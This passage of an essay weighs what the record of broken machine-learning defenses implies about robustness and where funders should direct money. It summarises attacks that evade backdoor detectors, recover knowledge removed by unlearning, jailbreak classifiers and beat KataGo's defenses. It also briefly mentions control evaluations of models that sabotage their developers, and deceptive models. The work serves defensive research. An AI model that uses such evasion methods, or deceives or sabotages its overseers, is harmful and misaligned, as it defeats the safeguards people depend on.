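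CaMeL offers little help against jailbreaks, because the attacker writes the request that the plan comes from, and the harm lies in what the model writes for the user. Software that releases only answers that pass a check, like the check that kept secrets safe in the 2026 tests, guarantees that every answer the user sees has passed, whatever the user wrote and however badly the model behaved.

The guarantee covers only the property that C tests. A check for a particular password stops every answer that contains it exactly, but lets through one that spells it backwards unless the programmer has included that case. No such test exists for harmful advice, so developers still have to rely on classifiers against jailbreaks. The best available measure of the protection is still how much effort it takes to get past them.

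## How far should the record change an estimate of tractability?

How far a long list of broken defenses should lower an estimate of tractability depends on how the defenses got onto the list. It also depends on how likely they were to fail even if robustness is achievable and their designers merely tested them badly.

### What is the record a sample of?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, came close to taking a census of image-classifier defenses. They wanted real defenses on which to test whether language models can carry out attacks by themselves. They started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint archive in ten years, and narrowed them down in stages:

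- Just over 10,000 papers seemed to concern adversarial machine learning.
- Of these, 1,652 seemed to propose a defense. A language model made this selection, and the team let it include doubtful cases so as to miss few real ones.
- 211 clearly proposed a defense, came with public code and differed enough from one another.
- 46 had code that the team could get running. These papers supplied 51 implementations, since some had more than one.

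The team also counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later research showed to be ineffective. Thirty is about 2% of 1,652 and 14% of 211, while the 2020 study broke thirteen out of thirteen. None of these figures gives the failure rate of published defenses, because dividing by 1,652 or 211 counts defenses that nobody has attacked as if they had survived, and the 2020 study covers only thirteen hand-picked papers.

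The way researchers get credit affects which defenses they attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the academic community does not usually see breaking a single defense as a contribution, so researchers tend to look for a fault that many defenses share. A defense is therefore more likely to enter the record if it resembles others that an expert already suspects are flawed.

The 2018 study avoided this problem by examining every relevant paper from one conference, where seven of nine defenses failed at least partly. But with only nine papers, even if they were a random sample of all similar ones, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

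The failure rate also depends on whether one counts papers or ideas. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training that change how the network is trained but not how one would attack it. Carlini and colleagues kept only one or a few of them, since an attack on one would probably work on the rest. That is sensible for a benchmark, but adversarial training is also the main family of defenses that has held up, so leaving out its variants mostly leaves out defenses that held up. If 40 of 100 papers propose variants of one sound idea and the other 60 propose different ideas that all fail, the failure rate is 60% of papers but 98% of ideas.

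The record is also distorted because failed attacks often go unpublished, since an outsider who cannot break a defense has little to publish. If outsiders attack 100 defenses, break 50, and publish 45 of the breaks but only 5 of the failed attacks, a reader of the literature will see that 90% of published attacks succeeded.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for language models that use software tools, gives a small example of how weak attacks can be left out of reported results. It omits tests of an existing attack, AutoDojo, on one model because the attack did little better there than the benchmark's original attacks. An appendix mentions this omission, but an outsider's failed attack may go entirely unrecorded. The thirteen breaks of 2020 are less affected by this problem because the attackers reported on every defense they had initially selected.

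Measuring a fair failure rate would require one competent attacker to try every defense. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this. Their most successful agent on real research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level for 11 of the 51 implementations. Running the agents cost less than $4 per defense.

The other 40 implementations did not necessarily withstand the attack. For 20 of them, the agent never got the classifier into a usable form, and for another nine it could not obtain a gradient. No agent succeeded against any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. An agent using an earlier Claude model succeeded against 18 of 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as tidy exercises. Messy code therefore protected many of the defenses, at least from these agents.

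Automated attackers have improved since then. *Claudini* (2026) reports that language-model agents designed attacks against other language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If such agents become reliable, researchers could use them to attack every defense in a census under the same conditions and measure the failure rate, which cannot be calculated from the published record.

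### Do defenses fail in other areas?

The best-known defenses against other attacks on machine learning have a record much like that of defenses for image classifiers. This suggests that the image-classifier record does not reflect only the habits of one small field.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. A common defense removes unusual examples before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that many existing attacks failed against this defense because their designers had not accounted for it. They then designed three attacks that did, and raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% by adding only 3% poisoned data.

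A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Many defenses look for poisoned training images by examining the model's internal activity, assuming that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that a wide range of existing attacks produce such clusters. They then designed attacks that used more varied triggers and weakened the association between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. These attacks made the clusters harder to separate, and the defenses that shared the assumption performed poorly.

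Backdoor defenses can also fail against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on such defenses in *SoK* and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. They re-tested around fifteen defenses with five standard attacks. On ImageNet, only Metasift stopped the backdoors while leaving the model accurate. On a smaller dataset, Metasift reduced the model's accuracy to below 10% against one difficult attack. More than 73% of the surveyed defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so many designers may not have known how their methods behaved on larger images.

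Unlearning methods such as RMU are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that a jailbreak cannot uncover it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested RMU with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly, and RMU reduced this to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the team removed certain patterns from the model's internal activity, accuracy rose to 64.7%. Training the RMU model instead on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material raised accuracy to 61.6%. The ten examples could not have taught the model the answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model after RMU.

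This was not strictly a break, because RMU's designers had assumed an attacker without access to the model's internals. But anyone who downloads an open model has that access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering still struggle. It notes that designers have trained each method against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggests more varied training might help.

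These areas add less evidence than you might expect from their number. Nasr and colleagues chose them, along with defenses that protect the privacy of training data, to illustrate a pattern of failure. Some researchers also worked on attacks in several areas. Florian Tramèr, for example, worked on the thirteen breaks of 2020, the language-model study of 2025 and the unlearning study. If these researchers are unusually skilled, or unusually good at picking weak targets, they will get similar results in every area they study.

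### Three defenses for a Go program

The evidence from Go is different because the people who tested the defenses had no reason to exaggerate how well those defenses worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to protect KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. An earlier team had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games. Amateurs could defeat this adversary, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group.

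Conditions favoured the defender. The attacker could make only legal moves, KataGo was already superhuman, and people who knew about the trick could easily teach a beginner to avoid it. Playing well and resisting attack also did not necessarily conflict, since losing to an adversary is bad play.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses:

1. **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary. After further training against this version, the adversary won 92% of games, using only 8% as much computation as the defense. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason.
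2. **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** Over nine rounds, the team trained an adversary, trained KataGo to resist it, and started again. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on. A new adversary beat it 81% of the time after less than 5% as much training computation.
3. **A different neural network.** The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

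Neither poor testing nor ignorance of the weakness can explain these results. The team tested each defense properly, by training new adversaries against it, and reported that all three had failed. KataGo had already trained on many examples of the ring attack and still lost to variations that a person would find no harder to handle.

However, the defenses did increase the computation needed for attacks. One adversary beat the version from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games, but only 4% when that version searched more deeply before each move. A different adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the defense, still won 42% of games against an even deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. They suggest that a program trained on enough different attacks might become fully robust. In the nine-round experiment, finding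 attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a more efficient way to find attacks would help the defender.

Three defenses for one program, KataGo, are a small sample, and KataGo's developer had devoted less than 1% of the program's training games to the attack. But the result is evidence against the view that the field lacks only competent testing.

### What thirteen breaks can prove

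Bayes' rule gives a way to ask how much a set of breaks should change someone's mind. Suppose that a reader is undecided between two hypotheses, that robustness is intractable and that designers tested their defenses badly. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(breaks | intractable) / P(breaks | badly tested).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the breaks are under each hypothesis. If they are equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and a reader who was undecided should remain so.

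All the probabilities in the following example are invented. The reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1. If robustness is intractable, an expert attacker is certain to break all thirteen defenses. If the designers merely tested badly, the attacker breaks each defense with probability q, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio is then

1 / q¹³.

If q = 0.9, the chance of thirteen breaks under bad testing is 0.9¹³, or about 0.254. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.254 ≈ 3.9. This moves the odds of intractability from even odds to 3.9 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 3.9 / 4.9, or about 80%. If q = 0.98, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 and the probability rises to 57%.

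The calculation also assumes that the thirteen breaks are independent. If all thirteen defenses had the same fault, finding it in one would make the other twelve breaks predictable, and the thirteen breaks would count as roughly one observation. The table shows the probability of intractability for different numbers of independent observations.

| Chance of each break under bad testing | 13 independent observations | 5 | 1 |
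|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 63% | 53% |
| 98% | 57% | 53% | 51% |

The thirteen broken defenses probably count as somewhere between one and thirteen independent failures. Tramèr and colleagues tried to choose defenses that would not fail in the same way, but found afterwards that some of them could. Of the six themes that recur in their attacks, the most common was attacking the whole defense or something close to it, which applied to seven of the thirteen. They say that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen.

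q is probably high, because an attack in the 2020 study only had to refute the designers' claim. A competent attacker can refute a claim inflated by weak tests even if the defense has some real value. We should therefore expect almost as many breaks from bad testing as from intractability.

But q could also be lower than 90%. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, so one might have expected more of their defenses to hold. If q is 75% and the thirteen breaks are independent, the likelihood ratio is 42 and the probability of intractability is 98%. The conclusion is very sensitive to q, which nobody has measured.

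Robustness could also be both hard to achieve and hard to test, and the difficulty of testing could be one reason progress is slow. The breaks should lower our estimate of tractability somewhat, but not every additional break is fresh evidence. After ten defenses have failed because their gradients were misleading, we learn very little from an eleventh that fails for the same reason.

### Evidence that separates the readings better

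A defense that survives is useful evidence because the two hypotheses predict different results, especially if "intractable" means that no defense can make a lasting difference. Suppose that intractability in this strong sense implies only a 2% chance that any defense would keep a useful level of protection through years of competent attack, while the bad-testing hypothesis implies a 50% chance. Finding one survivor then multiplies the odds of intractability by 0.02 / 0.50, or 1/25. Even after thirteen breaks had raised those odds to 3.9 to 1, the survivor would reduce them to about 0.16 to 1, a probability of 14%.

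These numbers are invented too, but adversarial training really has withstood attacks. A single durable success can outweigh many failures, because there should be none if the strong claim were true.

Defenses that have survived attack provide less evidence about the weaker claim that extra money buys little robustness. Someone who holds that view can accept that adversarial training works and still expect each further improvement to cost more than the last.

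How much the record should change the estimate also depends on why the defenses failed. The breaks of 2020 were largely due to designers repeating the same testing errors, which is evidence of bad testing. Better testing should at least stop researchers from wasting effort on such defenses. In the Go results, the same weakness reappeared after the defenders had identified it and made a competent attempt to train it away, which is evidence that robustness is hard.

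Trends in the effort an attack takes, or in accuracy under a fixed strong attack, come closest to measuring tractability. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has levelled off, but the UK AI Security Institute's attack times suggest that developers of language models can still make attacks much harder for at least some kinds of request. Neither trend can be turned into a figure for tractability, because there is no matching record of the resources defenders used.

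### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also break most of one another's ideas, yet people rely on cryptography every day. In 2016, NIST, the US standards agency, began a contest to find encryption and signature methods that could withstand a quantum computer. Schneier, who had taken part in two earlier NIST contests, likens the agency's contests in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* to "demolition derbies", in which participants submit designs and spend years attacking each other's. The earlier contests produced the cipher AES in 2001 and the hash function SHA-3 in 2015.

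Many designs in the post-quantum contest failed, some late. Rainbow, a signature scheme, reached the third round as a finalist before a new attack broke it in 2022. SIKE, a method for exchanging secret keys, survived three rounds before two researchers broke it over a weekend that same year. NIST still published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, based on other mathematical problems.

Bernstein, in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, compared the failure rates of three groups of designs from the contest. As Bernstein (2023) summarised the results:

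- 48% of the 69 designs in the first round were broken by November 2023.
- Of those that nobody had broken by the end of that round, 25% were.
- Of those that NIST selected for the second round, 36% were.

The designs the agency chose had failed more often than all the designs still unbroken at the end of the first round, taken as a group. Expert opinion was a poor guide to which designs would last, even in a mature field with an organised contest. A field with a high failure rate can still succeed eventually.

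People still disagree about how complete that success is. Bernstein (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) still recommends using the new methods together with older elliptic-curve cryptography, because the new methods' specifications may turn out to be weak and their software often contains bugs. Combining them protects the user if the new method fails but the older one holds.

The analogy with machine learning has several weaknesses. "Broken" means something far stricter in cryptography. Carlini (2021) compared the attack success rates that researchers tolerate in three fields, drawing on a talk by Evans:

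| Field | Success rate a good design allows | Success rate at which it counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (one in two) | 2⁰ (every time) |

The 48% failure rate among first-round designs in the NIST contest is not directly comparable with failure rates in machine learning, because cryptographers apply a much stricter test. They may discard a cipher because an attack is twice as likely to succeed as it should be, even if the chance is still far too small to matter in practice. By that standard, every defended image classifier is broken, including the best one on CIFAR-10.

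Cryptography has also progressed faster than research on adversarial examples. In a talk, Carlini (2022) said that cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, which he called "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break, though he added that this research had obviously made some progress.

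Cryptography may have succeeded for reasons that machine learning cannot copy. Its designers build on hardness assumptions, mathematical problems that they believe no attacker can solve in a practical amount of time. They can often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve the underlying problem. If a key has k bits, trying every possible key takes up to

2ᵏ attempts,

so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work and costs the defender very little. An assumption can be wrong, as the failures of SIKE and Rainbow showed, but designers can then move to a different problem.

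Defenders of machine-learning models have no comparable computational advantage over attackers. In the Go experiments, attackers beat defended programs using 5% to 26% of the computation used for the defense. Nasr and colleagues accept language-model defenses that rely on an attacker's limited computing power, but not if a few days on GPUs would break them.

Some theoretical work suggests that computational hardness could help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) modifies an ordinary learning problem so that a model is robust only because the attacker has limited computing power. It is still unknown whether anything similar is possible for a natural task, such as classifying photographs. Hardness can also hurt the defender, as in the learning tasks that Bubeck and colleagues constructed.

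A cryptographer can choose an artificial problem because it is hard for attackers, whereas the developer of an image classifier has to label the photographs people take. The difference is smaller for systems built around a language model, because developers can sometimes restrict what the model is allowed to do instead of making it robust. Such restrictions do not depend on a hardness assumption.

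In 2021, Carlini described machine-learning security as "crypto pre-Shannon". Claude Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical theory of secrecy in the 1940s, and before then a long record of broken ciphers would have been a poor guide to what later cryptographers could achieve. The comparison makes a breakthrough in machine learning conceivable, but it gives no reason to expect one soon, since nobody has yet found an equivalent theory for the tasks people want these models to perform.

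## What should research funders infer?

A research funder could conclude from the broken defenses that robustness deserves less money because the field has little to show for its effort, or more money because competent work was rare. It could also conclude that the same money should go to different projects. People hold versions of all three views, though the sceptics discussed here would redirect most of the money rather than withdraw it.

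### The case for spending less

Researchers at FAR.AI came close to the first view in 2023. They described robustness as a crowded field with modest progress and advised people to be selective about which projects to take on. One of them called the problem largely intractable, though still worth improving at the margin. They preferred fault tolerance, which means designing a system to stay safe even when something fools one of its models.

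Their main worry was that training a language model can work like an attack on the reward model used to train it. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. The language model learns to give answers that score well. Some of those answers will be better, but others will be adversarial examples that the reward model overrates.

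A critic replied that weak robustness makes training more expensive but not dangerous, because people keep rating new answers and can correct the reward model when the language model starts to exploit it. On this view, people only have to rate more answers, and companies have a commercial reason to reduce that number. The FAR.AI side answered that the number could be enormous if people had to correct each adversarial example separately. Ordinary adversarial training also corrects a model repeatedly, and it had left models vulnerable. Another reply was that weak robustness has a use, since testers might jailbreak a deceptive model into revealing what it had done.

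This exchange concerns how much robustness is worth, which a funder has to estimate separately from tractability. Timing also affects that value. The FAR.AI researchers expected that once much of the economy depends on AI, spending on robustness could rival all of today's spending on information security. If so, a grant made now matters mostly for harms that occur before spending reaches that level.

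### Did small-change research address real threats?

A stronger argument for redirecting the money is that much of the research addressed attacks nobody would carry out. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or system that an attacker could fool only with a change too small to notice, and found none.

A common example in papers was an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning. Real attackers also tolerate visible changes. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter because viewers don't mind the cropping, and spammers design their images from scratch.

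Gilmer and colleagues used visible changes to attack the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. When they changed only the background, without limit, and left the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, and typically took six attempts. Neither result is a break in the strict sense, but an attacker has no reason to stay within the limit.

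An attacker who can choose any picture can submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defense that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 4.8% for a network with ordinary training. An attacker would therefore need about eight photographs on average to find an error, instead of 21.

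Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and reuse them. A designer should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present. Let a be accuracy on ordinary inputs and r accuracy under attack, with subscript 0 for the undefended model and 1 for the defended one. The defended model makes fewer mistakes overall if the share of inputs that come from an attacker exceeds

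(a₀ − a₁) / [(a₀ − a₁) + (r₁ − r₀)].

The defense lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean inputs from 95.2% to 87.3%. If it raises accuracy on attacked inputs from zero to 45.8%, it improves overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacked (7.9 / 53.7). If a better attack had cut the 45.8% to 10%, that threshold would have been 44%. An inflated test result can therefore lead someone to deploy a defense that causes more errors than it prevents.

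Goodfellow also defended small-change research as basic science. He and two colleagues had proposed it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack, and evaluation had proved difficult.

Later events partly support both sides. We can learn little about jailbreaks from work on small input changes, because jailbreaks aren't limited to small changes. But researchers who had learned to attack image defenses later used the same approach to expose weak language-model defenses. A funder could reasonably still pay for small-change research as science, but a few more points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be a poor reason for a security grant.

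### The largest private funder

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, treated past failures as a reason to pay for new ideas. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call listed 21 research areas, five of them under adversarial machine learning, and marked four of those five as favourites:

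- inputs that make a model competently pursue goals its developers tried to prevent;
- control evaluations, which test whether monitoring would stop a model that was trying to sabotage its developers;
- backdoors and other stress tests of training methods;
- alternatives to adversarial training.

The fifth, robust unlearning, was on the list but was not a favourite.

These priorities only partly address the problem of hostile users. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, says that in the first area the funder cares more about failures that occur without an attacker than about deliberate attacks. Research on alternatives to adversarial training had to improve a single model, so pipelines that add filters or monitors did not qualify. Open Philanthropy reasoned that monitors have defects too and that attackers may learn to evade them. Several filters did fail in 2025,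 which supports that concern, but the most durable protection against prompt injection has come from software outside the model. Such software would also have fitted poorly into the control area, where Open Philanthropy favoured problems that standard security measures cannot solve.

The guide named circuit breakers and latent adversarial training among the promising alternatives. Scale AI's testers had got past versions of both by August 2024, but the funder rightly invited applicants to study how well these methods hold up against new kinds of attack. It also noted that latent adversarial training inherits a limitation from research on small changes. The method looks for harmful internal activity within a small distance ε of activity the model has already shown, and an unusual prompt could produce activity far outside that range.

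Funders can prevent weak testing through the conditions they attach to grants. To qualify for funding, an unlearning method had to be tested against attackers with full access to the model's parameters, which would have ruled out the evaluation that made RMU look successful. The conditions for control evaluations were looser, requiring a strong attacking team but allowing the same people to attack and defend, even though designers have repeatedly failed to break their own defenses before outsiders broke them.

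The sums have since grown much larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, which works on control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

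These totals do not show how much goes to robustness, and most of the named grants have other aims. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. For a funder short of staff time, one large programme that re-tests many defenses has an advantage over dozens of small grants for new ones, because it requires fewer decisions.

### Governments, companies and prizes

DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, plans to give the UK AI Security Institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the same total. That budget pays for all the institute's work, including tests of what models can do and attacks on their safeguards.

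The AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, its Challenge Fund has £5 million for AI security research and gives up to £200,000 per project, so it can support at least 25 projects. The institute's larger Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding when its first 60 grants were announced, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers. Alignment research overlaps with robustness research but mostly concerns a model's goals, not whether an outsider can fool it.

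The AI companies' collective effort is smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports just over $5 million for 11 projects, on topics including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. FAR.AI, which ran the leaderboard tests, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences.

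Prizes have been small by comparison. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000, and a jailbreak of Anthropic's prototype classifiers could earn up to $15,000. Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to a UK bounty programme for new evaluations and to SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks. Prizes pay only for results, but their rules affect what people work on. In the $20,000 competition, a reward for the shortest attack led participants to trim attacks that already worked.

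### Comparing kinds of grant

Each kind of grant addresses a different failure, and a funder should decide in advance what result would count as success.

| Grant | Failure it addresses | Result that would show it working |
|---|---|---|
| New defenses, tested by their designers | Too few methods work | The protection lasts through years of attack by outsiders |
| Independent re-evaluation | Published claims are too high | New claims shrink less when outsiders test them |
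| Paid human red-teaming | Automated attacks miss what people find | Equally skilled attackers need more hours each year |
| Shared standards | Developers leave known weaknesses open | Models that pass also take experts longer to break |
| Certified methods | Nobody knows the true robust accuracy | Proofs cover larger changes at useful accuracy |
| Designs that assume the model can be fooled | A fooled model causes harm | Attackers fool the model but cannot cause a forbidden action, and users still get their work done |

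Grants for new defenses that only the designers test have the worst record. They are still worth considering, because adversarial training and Constitutional Classifiers also began as new defenses. A funder could hold back part of the money until the team has released its code and trained model and an outsider has attacked them. For security work, Gilmer and colleagues would also require the designers to name at least one real system that faces the threat they have in mind.

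Independent re-evaluation takes relatively little work. Breaking thirteen defenses in 2020 took four researchers two months, or less than three weeks of one person's time per defense. Outside funding could make a large difference because this work earns little academic credit. The money is best spent on re-testing defenses before publication, or on re-testing those based on new ideas.

Results from the leaderboard suggest that funders would learn more by paying experts to adapt their attacks to the strongest models than to weaker ones. Neither the expert's attacks nor random combinations broke the two strongest models. Against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's attacks worked far more often, but Timm and colleagues found that both methods exposed the same weak points. The two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and topic, so cheap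 random search is enough to show where a weak model is weak.

Standards are meant to bring the weakest developers up to the level of the others. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered combination of common techniques should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, while one that passes may still be insecure. They recommend separate filters on the request and the answer, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity, so that an attacker who gets past one safeguard still faces another.

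Because the first version of the standard is a static test, developers may train their models to pass it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is another attempt at common rules. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* objects that today's evaluations focus on the model and miss other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A standard that covered those would be harder to satisfy by training alone.

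The objection that real attackers don't restrict themselves to small changes applies fully to certified methods. These methods are still a reasonable choice for a funder of basic science, who can wait for proofs about more realistic attacks.

Designs that assume the model can be fooled currently look like the best investment against prompt injection. FAR.AI researchers compared them to limiting a computer program's privileges so that a flaw in it does less damage. They also suggested that developers could periodically return the language model to an earlier version and retrain it with the corrected reward model, so that it does not keep habits it learned by exploiting the reward model's earlier mistakes. This would take more computation, and it would still fail if the reward model made the same mistake twice.

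Outsiders have not yet tested CaMeL or Progent thoroughly, so a grant to attack such systems may be more useful than a grant to design another one. Protection against jailbreaks needs separate funding, because these designs do little to prevent them.

### Who gains from cheaper testing?

*Claudini* showed in 2026 that AI agents can find stronger attacks than the published ones. The paper proposes such automated testing as the minimum for evaluating any defense, and raises the question of how this testing will shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

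Designers of new defenses have lacked the skill to break their own work, and an agent could supply some of it before publication. Carlini, Rando and colleagues put the computing cost at $4 per defense at most, so a run against all 211 distinct defenses with public code would cost under $850. But the team could not get most of that code running, so a funder who wants a full census would mostly be paying engineers to repair old software. Funders could avoid that expense in future by requiring grantees to release working code.

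The effect on deployed models is harder to predict. A developer can run the agents before release, with full access to the model and no risk of having an account blocked, advantages that an outsider attacking a closed model lacks. But the developer has to turn each discovery into a repair that also stops similar attacks. In the nine-round Go experiment, most of the defender's computation went into finding attacks, so a more efficient search would have saved most of that computation without guaranteeing that the repairs held.

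Cheaper testing probably helps the developers of closed models more than their attackers, provided the developers use it and act on the results, but it favours the attackers of open models. Anyone can attack a downloaded copy of an open model in private, with better agents every year, and the developer cannot update that copy. Funders can help developers by paying for tests before release and by asking grantees to give developers time to respond before publishing an attack on a live system.

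### Do the developers leave room for philanthropy?

Companies have strong reasons to protect their products, and Anthropic and OpenAI already invest heavily in safeguards. A philanthropist who pays for another filter on their models probably adds little to what the companies would do anyway.

Developers have less reason to pay for work that embarrasses them or helps their competitors, such as public comparisons between companies, attacks on open models and reports of failed defenses. More research on defenses would do little for Grok and Gemini if, as Timm and colleagues say, their developers could adopt methods that competitors already use. Publicity, customers or regulators may give them a reason to adopt those methods.

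Independence is another reason for outside funding. A company that funds the people who test its models can influence which tests they run and which results they publish, even without intending to. Philanthropies and governments can pay for testers who do not depend on the companies, but they cannot give those testers access to unreleased models without the developer's consent.

The rapid growth of philanthropic budgets weakens the general claim that AI safety is neglected. The case for a particular robustness grant now depends on whether anyone else would fund that kind of work. Others seem less likely to fund attacks on fault-tolerant systems or independent re-evaluation than to fund new defenses.

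### A worked grant decision

Suppose a funder has $2 million (all figures in this example are invented). Developing a defense costs $200,000 and having outsiders re-test it costs $50,000, so the funder can pay for ten defenses tested only by their designers, or eight that outsiders also re-test. Every designer reports success. A developer then picks one defense at random from those that have not failed, and adopts none if all have failed. A defense that really works is worth $10 million.

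Let p be the chance that a new defense works, and m the chance that a useless one passes the re-test. If working defenses always pass, the share that pass is

s = p + (1 − p) · m.

Without re-tests, the developer ends up with a working defense with probability p. With re-tests of n independent defenses, the probability is

(p / s) · [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance that a defense that passed really works, and the second is the chance that at least one passes. With p = 10%, m = 10% and n = 8, s is 19%, the factors are 53% and 81%, and their product is 43%. Re-testing therefore raises the expected value from $1 million to $4.3 million, although the funder pays for two fewer defenses.

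| Chance that a new defense works | Expected value, ten defenses without re-tests | Expected value, eight defenses with re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |
| 4% | $0.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 10% | $1.0 million | $4.3 million |
| 50% | $5.0 million | $9.1 million |

Re-testing is better in every row, so the funder can choose between these two plans without knowing how tractable robustness is. But whether either plan is worth $2 million depends on tractability. At least 20% of new defenses would have to work to justify the plan without re-tests, compared with about 4% for the plan with them.

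The advantage of re-testing depends on the testers' skill and on how much the defenses differ. If a useless defense passes 80% of the time instead of 10%, re-testing raises the chance of adopting a working defense only from 10% to 12%. If all eight defenses rely on the same idea and therefore succeed or fail together, that chance is 10% with or without re-testing, though re-tests would probably still expose most of the failures. The funder should therefore choose defenses that rely on different ideas and hire testers who have already broken strong defenses.
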